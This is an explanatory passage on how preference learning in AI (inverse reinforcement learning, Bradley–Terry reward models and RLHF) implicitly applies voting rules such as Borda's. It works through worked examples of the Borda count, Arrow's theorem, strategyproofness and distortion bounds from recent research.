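All these methods choose particular rewards while fitting the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) delays that choice. The developer declares a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. When the learner has to act, it picks the reward in the set under which the demonstrators' average behaviour scores furthest above some poor baseline.

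Learning from people who act differently can work even if none of them is good overall. In one experiment, a simulated grid contained 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, with 0 being perfect. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes.

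A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model scored the right answer higher than a nearly right one 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% from a model that scores every answer the same.

Besides the declared limits, the method assumes one true reward that every demonstrator pursues imperfectly. In the example of the three roads, suppose every possible reward divides a total weight of 1 between time and safety. If the developer declares that all the drivers are perfect, the fast drivers' behaviour requires a weight of at least 0.6 on time, and the safety-minded drivers' behaviour requires at most 0.4. No reward satisfies both, and the empty set of compatible rewards would be a useful warning that the drivers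 want different things.

If the developer instead allows every driver to fall short by 0.1, exactly one reward remains. It weights time and safety equally, which implies that everyone should have taken the ring road. The developer would then read the same record as two groups of drivers making mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who do not know the limits should start with loose ones and tighten them while checking performance. A developer who stopped tightening before every reward was ruled out would never find out that the drivers had different goals.

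### An inner reward from two caregivers

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a learner that got its values from a caregiver's reactions, not from demonstrations, and kept them after the caregiver left. It had earned 0.4 for reaching the green square and lost 0.045 for each step forward. The researchers trained its inner model of the caregiver's rewards to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual rewards.

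The learner had trained on grids with one obstacle, but it could use its inner reward to keep learning in grids with five, where it did about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded it only when another player reached a green square, which required the learner to move a boulder first. The learner continued to help after the caregiver was gone. But when the researchers trained the inner model on only a twelfth of the data, the learner went round in loops, and its inner reward rose while it reached the square less often.

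Rong and Kleiman-Weiner included only one caregiver, but we can use the squared error to work out what would happen with two. Suppose one caregiver gives 0.4 when the learner reaches the square, the other gives −0.4, and they react equally often. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0. The learner would then treat a square that people felt strongly about like one that nobody had reacted to. Once both caregivers had left, it would have no reason to make the effort to go there.

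If the second caregiver were merely indifferent and gave 0, the mean would be 0.2. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also balanced their training batches, because rewards of zero were much more common than positive ones. If the learner reached the square on one step in ten, and half of each batch consisted of positive rewards, the predicted reward for the square would be about 0.38, almost what it would be without the indifferent caregiver. The balancing would have largely settled the disagreement, although it was done for another reason.

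Caregivers who value different things would cause less trouble. If one rewarded the learner when it reached its own square and the other when another player reached that player's square, a single network could learn both rewards, since they depend on different events. The learner would face a conflict only when it could not bring about both events.

When caregivers' reactions directly conflict, the learner could keep track of who reacted. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner registers only whether a caregiver is present. If it also registered which one, it could learn a separate inner reward for each and adapt to whoever was watching, as the 18-month-olds did with the angry adult. But after both caregivers had left, it would still have to decide how to act on two conflicting inner rewards.

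## What voting rule does ordinary preference learning already apply?

When two caregivers react in opposite ways, a learner that minimises squared error settles on the average of their reactions. Developers of language models usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons instead. This model also compromises between people who disagree, but the compromise is harder to see. Under simple conditions, it ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

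With three candidates, Borda's rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. In the bad-news example, 55 of the 100 observers rank frank figures (A) first, gentle figures (C) second and evasive reassurance (B) last. The other 45 rank C first, then B, then A. C wins with 145 points to A's 110 and B's 45, although 55 observers prefer A to C.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda score

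The Borda score expresses the same count as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative. If the alternative can be the option itself, which counts as a tie, the scores are 0.65 for C, 0.53 for A and 0.32 for B.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry rewards rank options in this order. It needs four conditions:

- The learner has unlimited comparisons, so it knows the exact share of people, P(y ≻ z), who prefer y to z.
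- Both options in each comparison come from independent draws from the same pool.
- Each option has its own score r(y), which the learner can set freely.
- The best-fitting scores are finite.

Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting the model then means minimising

L = −average over y and z of P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. For every option y, this gives

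average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right side is y's Borda score. The left side is the model's predicted chance that y beats a random alternative. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every option and always rises with t. Each option y has Borda score f(r(y)), so of any two options, the one with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

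Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for scoring tournaments in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They added a small penalty on large rewards to cover cases with no finite best fit, such as when everyone prefers one option to all the others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with this penalty, an option's observed win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a multiple of its reward. Both terms rise with the reward, so ranking options by reward still gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

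### Why C wins although most people prefer A

If A's reward is set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for C and about −0.99 for B. The table compares the model's predictions with the observers' choices.

| Comparison | Observers who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 55% | 37% |
| A against B | 55% | 73% |
| C against B | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong by about 18 percentage points on every comparison, but it matches each option's average win rate. In both columns, A wins 55% of its contests on average, B wins 22.5% and C wins 72.5%. The model has only one score per option, so it cannot match all three comparisons and fits the averages instead.

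C leads because the rule counts the places between options. The 55 put A one place above C, while the 45 put C two places above A, so C gains 90 points on A and loses only 55. The rule gives a two-place gap twice the weight of a one-place gap, although nobody told the learner how strongly anyone felt.

Reinforcement learning then turns a modest lead into a large one. In the standard formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where a larger β lets the model move further from where it started. If the model began by giving A, B and C equally often, it would give C 55% of the time with β = 1 and 93% with β = 5. With no limit on how far the model can move, it would always give C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls this the maximal Borda rule and contrasts it with Nash learning, which compares whole policies and implements a different rule called maximal lotteries.

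### The other options help decide the winner

If the developer removes B, A beats C by 55 votes to 45 and gets the higher reward. Nobody has changed their mind about A or C, and all 100 people rank B below C. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is partly about what else we must give up to rule out this kind of dependence on a third option.

B doesn't have to disappear completely. Against an opponent drawn from the pool, C's win rate minus A's is

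0.45 × (share of B in the pool) − 0.05 × (share of A and C together)

So C wins only if B makes up more than a tenth of the pool. A language model usually generates the answers in the pool, so how often it produces each answer helps determine which one people are said to prefer.

This can even reverse the result between rounds of training. After the first round with β = 5, the model would give B about once in 2,000 answers. If the developer then collected comparisons of these new answers and fitted a new reward to only those comparisons, A would win.

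The fitted ranking also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they compare only A with C and C with B, the fit puts A ahead of C, because 55% prefer A to C. If they compare only A with B and C with B, it puts C ahead of A, because everyone prefers C to B but not everyone prefers A to B. Neither dataset meets the theorem's condition that the two options in each comparison are drawn independently. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this sensitivity to the choice of pairs as a key limitation of RLHF.

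Language models also tend to produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the pool contains several versions of A, one C and one B, and people have no preference on average between the versions of A. With eight versions of A, A and C tie. With nine, every version of A outranks C. The extra versions help A only by reducing B's share of the pool, so nine versions of C would also make A win. Extra versions of B would help C.

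Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning is, in general, sensitive to near-copies. They want a method that gives an added near-copy almost the same reward as the original and barely changes the rewards of the existing answers. Their method measures how similar answers are, for example by the distance between numerical representations of the text. It then weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. When the reward model is fitted, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

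If A, B and C each started with a third of that space, nine versions of A would share A's third. B would keep its third, and C would still win, as it did before A was copied. In a small test on one prompt, with language models acting as annotators, adding near-copies changed the ordinary rewards much more than the weighted ones.

The repair makes the outcome stable but doesn't ensure that it is right. B's influence now depends on how much of the space evasive answers occupy, which depends on how the developer measures distance between answers. A measure that groups answers by topic could treat A and C as near-copies, even though the observers care a great deal about the difference.

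### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues point out that keeping only the majority's label for each comparison turns Borda's rule into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. With only majority labels, every P(y ≻ z) is either 0 or 1, so an option's average win rate is the share of contests it wins. A beats both B and C, C beats only B, and B beats neither. A now gets the highest reward, so dropping the minority labels, which can look like data cleaning, has changed the winner.

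However, the change is complete only if the majority label reflects the whole population. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT had a single label, so taking the majority would not change them. With three random annotators per comparison, the chance that the panel prefers A to C rises only from 55% to about 57%. C still wins, because A must win more than two thirds of its contests with B and C to overtake it. With odd-sized panels, that takes at least 19 annotators per comparison. Panels of three to five, as in datasets such as HelpSteer2, would leave the result somewhere between the two rules, and C would still win in this example.

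### How a reward can contradict everybody

If everyone prefers option y to option z, Borda's rule ranks y above z. Anyone who prefers z to some third option also prefers y to that option, so y has the higher score. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, call this property unanimity or Pareto optimality.

The guarantee requires that each option's score can be set independently. Real reward models have to score answers nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features that answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when rewards are weighted sums of given features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank an option below one that everyone likes less. The same is true of many similar training losses, and it can happen even if the learner knows everyone's complete ranking.

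For example, suppose all 100 observers value warmth, but 55 of them like frankness and 45 dislike it just as strongly. The 55 value an answer at its warmth plus its frankness, and the 45 value it at its warmth minus its frankness.

| Answer | Frankness | Warmth | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.25 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.13 |
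| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, yet the fitted reward is lower for Z than for Y. The fitted weights are about 0.13 for frankness and about −0.14 for warmth, although nobody dislikes warmth.

Every other pair splits people 55 to 45, and a lead of 0.2 would match each of those splits on its own. W is three times as frank as X, so a weight on frankness that gives X enough of a lead over Y gives W too large a lead. W is also the only answer with much warmth, so fitting the model can lower its score by penalising warmth. The comparison between Z and Y works against this penalty, but only weakly, because Z is so slightly warmer than Y that changing the weight on warmth hardly affects how well the model predicts that choice.

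The error is tiny for Z and Y but could be large for other answers. If two new answers were equally frank, this reward would always score the colder one higher, and the gap would grow with the warmth of the other answer.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the situation to a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights from growing without limit, and minimizing the loss sets them mainly to fit the comparisons that affect the loss most. These are comparisons between very different answers and the kinds of comparison that occur most often. The fitted model can therefore go against a unanimous preference about a small or rare difference.

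A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. For each such model, they construct a set of answers and preferences that produces the failure. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers of fixed size.

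Changing the data worked better. For weighted sums of features, the fit always respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length, meaning that the two answers in every comparison differ by the same amount. Covering the directions evenly is not enough on its own. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, which would be enough to give warmth a positive weight in the example above. To cover all directions evenly, they may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

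Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the options that some set of feature weights would put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one with the most pairwise majority wins. This requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which option each majority prefers, but a dataset with one label per comparison does not show either directly.

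These proofs show only that the failure is possible, not how common it is. Large groups of annotators seldom agree completely, and developers often train the features along with the reward instead of fixing them in advance. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is better than another on all three could still get the lower reward.

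Even with richer features, scores can't always match the majority's preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of choices favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Crude features may not distinguish the first answer from the third, which forces their scores to be equal. Better features can separate all three answers, but no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

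Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts, one from failing to distinguish between answers and the other from preferences that no single score can match. Richer features reduce the first and tend to increase the second. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But extra features cannot worsen the best possible fit, because a model could always give them zero weight. The higher error with many features probably reflects the difficulty of fitting them.

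### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, including careless clicks, missing facts and conflicting values. Their theorem applies to all of these, because Borda's rule combines whatever the model is not given.

They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Preference learning therefore teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This saves most users a slight annoyance but deprives a minority of information they may need to afford college. Averaging how much each answer was worth to each student would have favoured mentioning the grant.

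They also ran a test on a real dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Reward models trained on this data scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% with only the harmlessness labels and 25.1% with both sets combined. The combined training data did not indicate which criterion each annotator had used.

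To address this, the researchers trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone and 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both. This drop revealed the hidden context without anyone having to record it. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range also helped. The best model of this kind preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard combined model.

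These 2023 experiments used models that are now old, but the diagnosis still applies to any reward model that pools its labels. However, careless clicking can also produce a wide range of scores, in which case judging an answer by its lowest plausible score would penalise it for its annotators' mistakes.

### Choosing the loss in order to choose the rule

If the training loss determines the voting rule, a developer could pick the rule first and then look for a loss that produces it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses for Copeland's rule and for Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In the bad-news example, 100 people each judge three pairs, making 300 choices. The ranking A, C, B contradicts 90 of them and C, A, B contradicts 100, so Kemeny's rule picks A.

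Counting contradictions is awkward for a neural network, because the count jumps when two options swap places and is flat everywhere else. An and colleagues smooth it out. If Δ is the reward of the option a person chose minus the reward of the other option, their Kemeny loss for that choice is

1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ))

As τ shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches 0 when the chosen option has the higher reward and 1 when it has the lower reward. The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−Δ)), keeps growing as the chosen option falls further behind and keeps shrinking as it moves further ahead. The new loss levels off in both directions, so everyone's preference for C over B stops raising C's reward once C is clearly ahead of B.

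An and colleagues prove that, as τ shrinks, the rewards that minimise this loss give Kemeny's ranking, or the closest ranking the model can represent. Their proof for the Copeland loss is weaker. It shows only that the loss favours the majority's choice when a single pair is considered alone. For one choice, that loss is

−tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)Δ²

where β controls how sharply it levels off and λ is a small penalty on large gaps. With a large β, the first term is close to −1 for a choice that the rewards agree with and to 1 for one that they contradict. Adding these terms up over everyone's choices counts contradictions, which is Kemeny's aim. Copeland's rule would count a 55–45 win the same as a unanimous one, but this loss gives the unanimous win ten times the weight. The two rules agree on the winner whenever one option beats every other by a majority, as A does, but they can differ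 when no option does.

In simulations with five to nine options, training with the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to select an option that beat all the others, while training with the Kemeny loss always selected it. The simulations let each option's score vary freely and involved no language model. Training a large model might be harder, because the Kemeny loss is almost flat wherever the model is confident, even when it is wrong, so training does little to correct confident mistakes. Shared features also remain a problem with the new loss. Ge and colleagues found that Kemeny's rule, too, can violate unanimity when the ranking has to come from a weighted sum of features.

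### Broad acceptability or bland compromise

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus choice, one that does consistently well against many alternatives even if it loses a particular contest. C fits that description because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. An assistant that must give every patient the same answer has good reason to avoid an answer that nearly half of them consider the worst.

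Borda's rule can also rank options in the same order as averaging people's values directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens if, roughly, people's values vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. That might be true of small differences in taste, but it is less likely when one option divides people and another doesn't.

In the original example, C also had the highest average value, but A could have the highest average under the same rankings. Suppose the 55 value A at 1, C at 0.1 and B at 0, while the 45 value C at 1, B at 0.99 and A at 0.98. A's average value is then 0.99 and C's is 0.51. Borda's rule still picks C, because the 45 rank C two places above A, even though they value the two almost equally.

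Critics of Borda's rule usually complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Suppose 65 of 100 readers rank a daring story first, a competent one second and a clumsy one last, while the other 35 rank the competent story first, the clumsy one second and the daring one last. The competent story wins by 135 points to 130, although almost two thirds of readers prefer the daring one. A system trained this way would learn to write competent stories. This matters more now that developers use human feedback largely for style, because a safe compromise may be writing that nobody considers good.

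Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of the 55 people who favour frank figures claimed to prefer evasive reassurance to the gentle answer, C would drop from 145 points to 109 and A would win with 110. Paid annotators who see two answers at a time have little motive to try this, and they don't know how others are voting. Members of the public who rate a chatbot's answers on a political dispute might have a motive and a good idea of which answer to mark down.

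## What has social choice theory proved about combining conflicting preferences?

Under Borda's rule, a third option can affect which of two others ranks higher, and people can gain by misreporting their rankings. Social choice theorists proved decades ago that, with three or more options, a rule that works from rankings alone can avoid these faults only by giving up something else that most people would want to keep.

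### When majorities go round in circles

Voting on two options at a time would stop third options from interfering, since the vote on A against C has nothing to do with B. But suppose three observers rank three answers like this:

| Observer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose observers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, observers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and observers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option a learner picks, two of the three observers would both prefer the same other option.

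Voting in stages doesn't help. If the learner compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C wins. A wins if it starts with B and C, and B wins if it starts with C and A. The answer left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He listed conditions that a good rule should meet and worked out which rules could meet them, instead of examining rules one by one. The table paraphrases the modern versions of these conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

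| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want |
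| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two |

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short argument that starts with any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship and identifies a voter who must be a dictator.

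1. Pick any option, b. If every person ranks b either first or last, the group must also rank b first or last. Suppose instead that the group put some option a at least level with b, and b at least level with another option c. Everyone could then move c above a without changing how they rank b against either. By independence, the group would still put a at least level with b and b at least level with c, and so a at least level with c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so the group must too, which is a contradiction.
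2. Let everyone rank b last, so that the group does as well. Then move b from last to first in one person's ranking at a time. The group must rank b first by the end, so at some point one person's change lifts b off the bottom. By step 1, b jumps straight to the top. Call this person Dana.
3. Take two other options, a and c. Let Dana rank a over b over c. Everyone who moved b before Dana keeps it first, everyone else keeps it last, and they can all rank a and c as they like. Everyone now ranks a against b as they did just before Dana's move, so the group prefers a to b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after it, so the group prefers b to c. The group therefore prefers a to c, even if Dana is the only person who does. By independence, the position of b cannot affect this, so Dana always gets her way on a and c.
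4. The same argument with c in the role of b produces a dictator over a and b. But Dana's move in step 2 changed the group's ranking of a and b, so that dictator must be Dana.

Every familiar rule therefore breaks at least one condition. Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles. Borda's rule breaks independence. In the bad-news example, some of the 55 could make the frank answer A beat the gentle answer C just by ranking the evasive answer B higher.

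Critics reject independence more often than any other condition. The encyclopedia entry describes an objection by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, based on the 2000 American presidential election. Independence requires the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, although Nader was on the ballot. A person's view of a third option can also be a sign of how strongly they feel about the other two. If 45 observers prefer even an evasive answer to frank figures, they may well dislike frank figures strongly.

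Relaxing the ordering condition is less promising. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that must produce consistent strict preferences but not necessarily consistent ties. He showed that any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy in which every member has a veto.

### Why honest voting is hard to guarantee

Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about strategic voting in the 1970s. If a rule always picks one winner based on everyone's rankings, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes get a better result by lying about their ranking. Theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by lying.

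Replacing Borda's rule with a more sophisticated one therefore can't remove every incentive for annotators to misreport their preferences if they know how the developer will use their labels.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither of two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences is strategyproof. For one method, they constructed a case in which a single well-informed annotator, who disagrees strongly with all the others, pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. This makes the trained system almost worthless on average, although a very good one was available.

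Requiring a method to be strategyproof, so that annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences, also limits how good an outcome it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average value. With 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. A dictatorship may please only one person, and a rule that always chooses between the same two options fails if both are useless.

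Both results are worst cases, and the researchers offer a method that does better under extra assumptions. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, then takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Exaggerating has little effect on a median, because someone already above it cannot raise it by claiming to be further above. The method is approximately strategyproof if the system can adjust each feature independently and the developer has enough varied comparisons from every annotator. The developer must also record who gave each label.

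*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule in the limit where annotators can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. The rule amounts to a separate vote on each issue, and no one gains by lying in a vote between two outcomes. But this would not protect the choice among the three answers to the patient from lying if each answer has its own score and a false vote for B over C helps A.

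### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Arrow proved that every rule violates at least one of his conditions in some cases, but not that every rule does so often or that all violations are equally serious. His theorem therefore seems to show less than some writers have concluded from it, which is that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, majority voting would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or less than 6%, whereas a dictatorship ignores everyone but the dictator every time. An and Du point out that classical guarantees in this field typically concern the worst case, regardless of which preferences people actually have.

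Majority voting can meet all of Arrow's other conditions when preferences have some structure, as they often do. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as answers ordered from least to most frank, and everyone has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if the number of voters is odd, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Choosing the median favourite is also strategyproof, meaning that no one can get a result they prefer by misreporting their favourite. Someone who wants a franker answer than the median can only move the median by claiming to want one less frank than it, which makes the chosen answer less frank.

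The bad-news answers fit this pattern if we order them from evasive (B) to gentle (C) to frank (A). The 55 prefer franker answers, and the 45 like C best. There are no ties, even though the number of voters is even, so majority voting ranks the answers A, C, B without a cycle. But when answers differ in frankness, length and tone, there may be no order that fits the pattern.

A learner could also draw one observer at random and give that person's favourite answer, which would be A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time. Nobody would gain by lying, and nobody would be a dictator. A machine that copies the split among its demonstrators does much the same thing. But if each of k people loves a different answer and they all like the same compromise almost as much, a random favourite pleases only about one person in k, while the compromise would nearly satisfy everyone.

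Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so the impossibility is partly due to missing information. If the learner knew how much each person valued each option, and could compare those values between people, it could choose the option with the highest average value. Averaging works for any set of values, never produces a cycle, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also compares A and C using only how much people value A and C.

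### Two sets of values behind the same rankings

The same bad-news rankings can come from values that favour C or values that favour A, as we saw with Borda's rule. The table compares the original values with a new invented set to show how much worse a wrong choice can be.

| | A: frank | C: gentle | B: evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values: each of the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Original values: each of the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
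| Original average | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
| New values: each of the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New values: each of the 45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| New average | 0.955 | 0.505 | 0.428 |

With the new values, the third option gives a misleading hint, because the 45 rank B above A but are content with any answer.

A rule that uses only rankings must make the same choice for both sets of values. If it picks A, the average value in its worse case is 0.55 when 0.945 was possible, so the best possible average is 1.72 times the one achieved. If it picks C, the ratio in its worse case is 1.89. Choosing A with 53% probability and C otherwise keeps the ratio below 1.29 in both cases, which is another reason theorists favor lotteries.

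Distortion is the worst such ratio over every set of values that fits the available information:

distortion = worst case of (best possible average value ÷ average value achieved)

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. Borda's rule has infinite distortion if people always choose the option they value more. Suppose three equal groups each love a different answer, and everyone ranks the same fourth answer second while placing no value on it. The fourth answer wins the Borda count with an average value of zero.

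### How much value a learner can lose

Real people are less predictable than that, and this turns out to be useful. Someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, so inconsistency gives some information about intensity. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this to prove less pessimistic bounds. They give each person a separate Bradley–Terry model, with values between 0 and 1:

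P(a person prefers y to z) = 1/(1 + exp(−η(u(y) − u(z))))

Here u(y) is how much that person values y, and η measures how strongly their choices depend on those values. If η is 0, the person chooses at random. As η grows, even a small difference in value makes them almost certain to choose the option they value more.

Choice probabilities follow a logistic curve, which flattens out as differences in value grow, so the learner can't work out average values by counting votes, as it could if the curve were a straight line. When η is 10, someone who values y more than z by 0.1 picks y 73% of the time, and someone who values it more by 1 picks it nearly 100% of the time. The second person cares ten times as much but moves the vote share only about twice as far from 50%.

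The flattening costs the learner at least a factor of

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

in the worst case, which is close to η/2 when η is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion than this, however many people take part. For Borda's rule, and so for ordinary reward learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, they prove that distortion is at most the square of this factor. They also show that it is at least about η when η is large. The table gives the two bounds for three values of η.

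| η | Chance of picking an option that is better by 0.1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The problem gets worse when people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. Maximal lotteries, a rule that picks its answer partly by chance, reaches the lower of the two bounds.

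The proof that no rule can do better uses a small minority with strong feelings. Take η = 10 and suppose that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority is only slightly more likely than not to vote against it, so votes between any two answers split 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.048, five times that of any other, but the learner can only find it by guessing.

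The best answer in this case is worth only 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fivefold loss is a drop of about 0.04. Distortion is a ratio, so it gives the same score to this small drop as to losing the same share of a large benefit. This makes it better for comparing rules than for predicting how dissatisfied people will be.

RLHF can do much worse once developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which the distortion grows exponentially with η. One answer is popular and appears in almost every comparison, but the starting model hardly ever produces it, so the penalty effectively limits the trained model to the other two. Their scores mostly reflect how each did against the popular answer, and a tiny minority can push the worse one ahead. The construction only works if the answers being compared are very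 different from the starting model's output. It is not known whether the loss can be this large when the starting model generates those answers.

### What a second comparison reveals

A developer might care about how evenly an answer's value is distributed, as well as its average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. A developer who dislikes inequality would choose the first, for example by multiplying people's values instead of adding them, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But to do this, the developer needs to know how widely people's values are spread.

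If each person compares only one pair of answers, the votes cannot show which traits people disagree about. Suppose half of one population likes frankness, the other half dislikes it just as much, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, half like warmth, half dislike it just as much, and nobody cares about frankness. If people choose at random when they don't care, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, even though a frank answer would divide the first and not matter to the second.

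Asking each person for a second comparison, like repeating a question, distinguishes people who are bitterly split over frankness from people who are indifferent to it. If each person judges two different pairs, each with a frank answer and a less frank one, those who are split will each favor the same side both times, while those who are indifferent will not choose consistently.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of people's values, including how many hold each combination. The proof requires that:

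- each person's values are a weighted sum of known features of the answers;
- everyone's list of weights has the same overall length;
- the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features;
- the developer can question a large number of people and knows which two choices came from the same person.

The main proof also assumes that people always choose the answer they value more, but the result extends to noisy choices.

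Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value. Let q be the direction in which two answers differ, such as "franker and slightly colder". If the developer picks these directions at random, then

average weights = (1/c) × average over q of (share of people who favour q) × q

where c is a constant that depends only on the number of features. The directions that people favour pull the estimate towards what they value on average.

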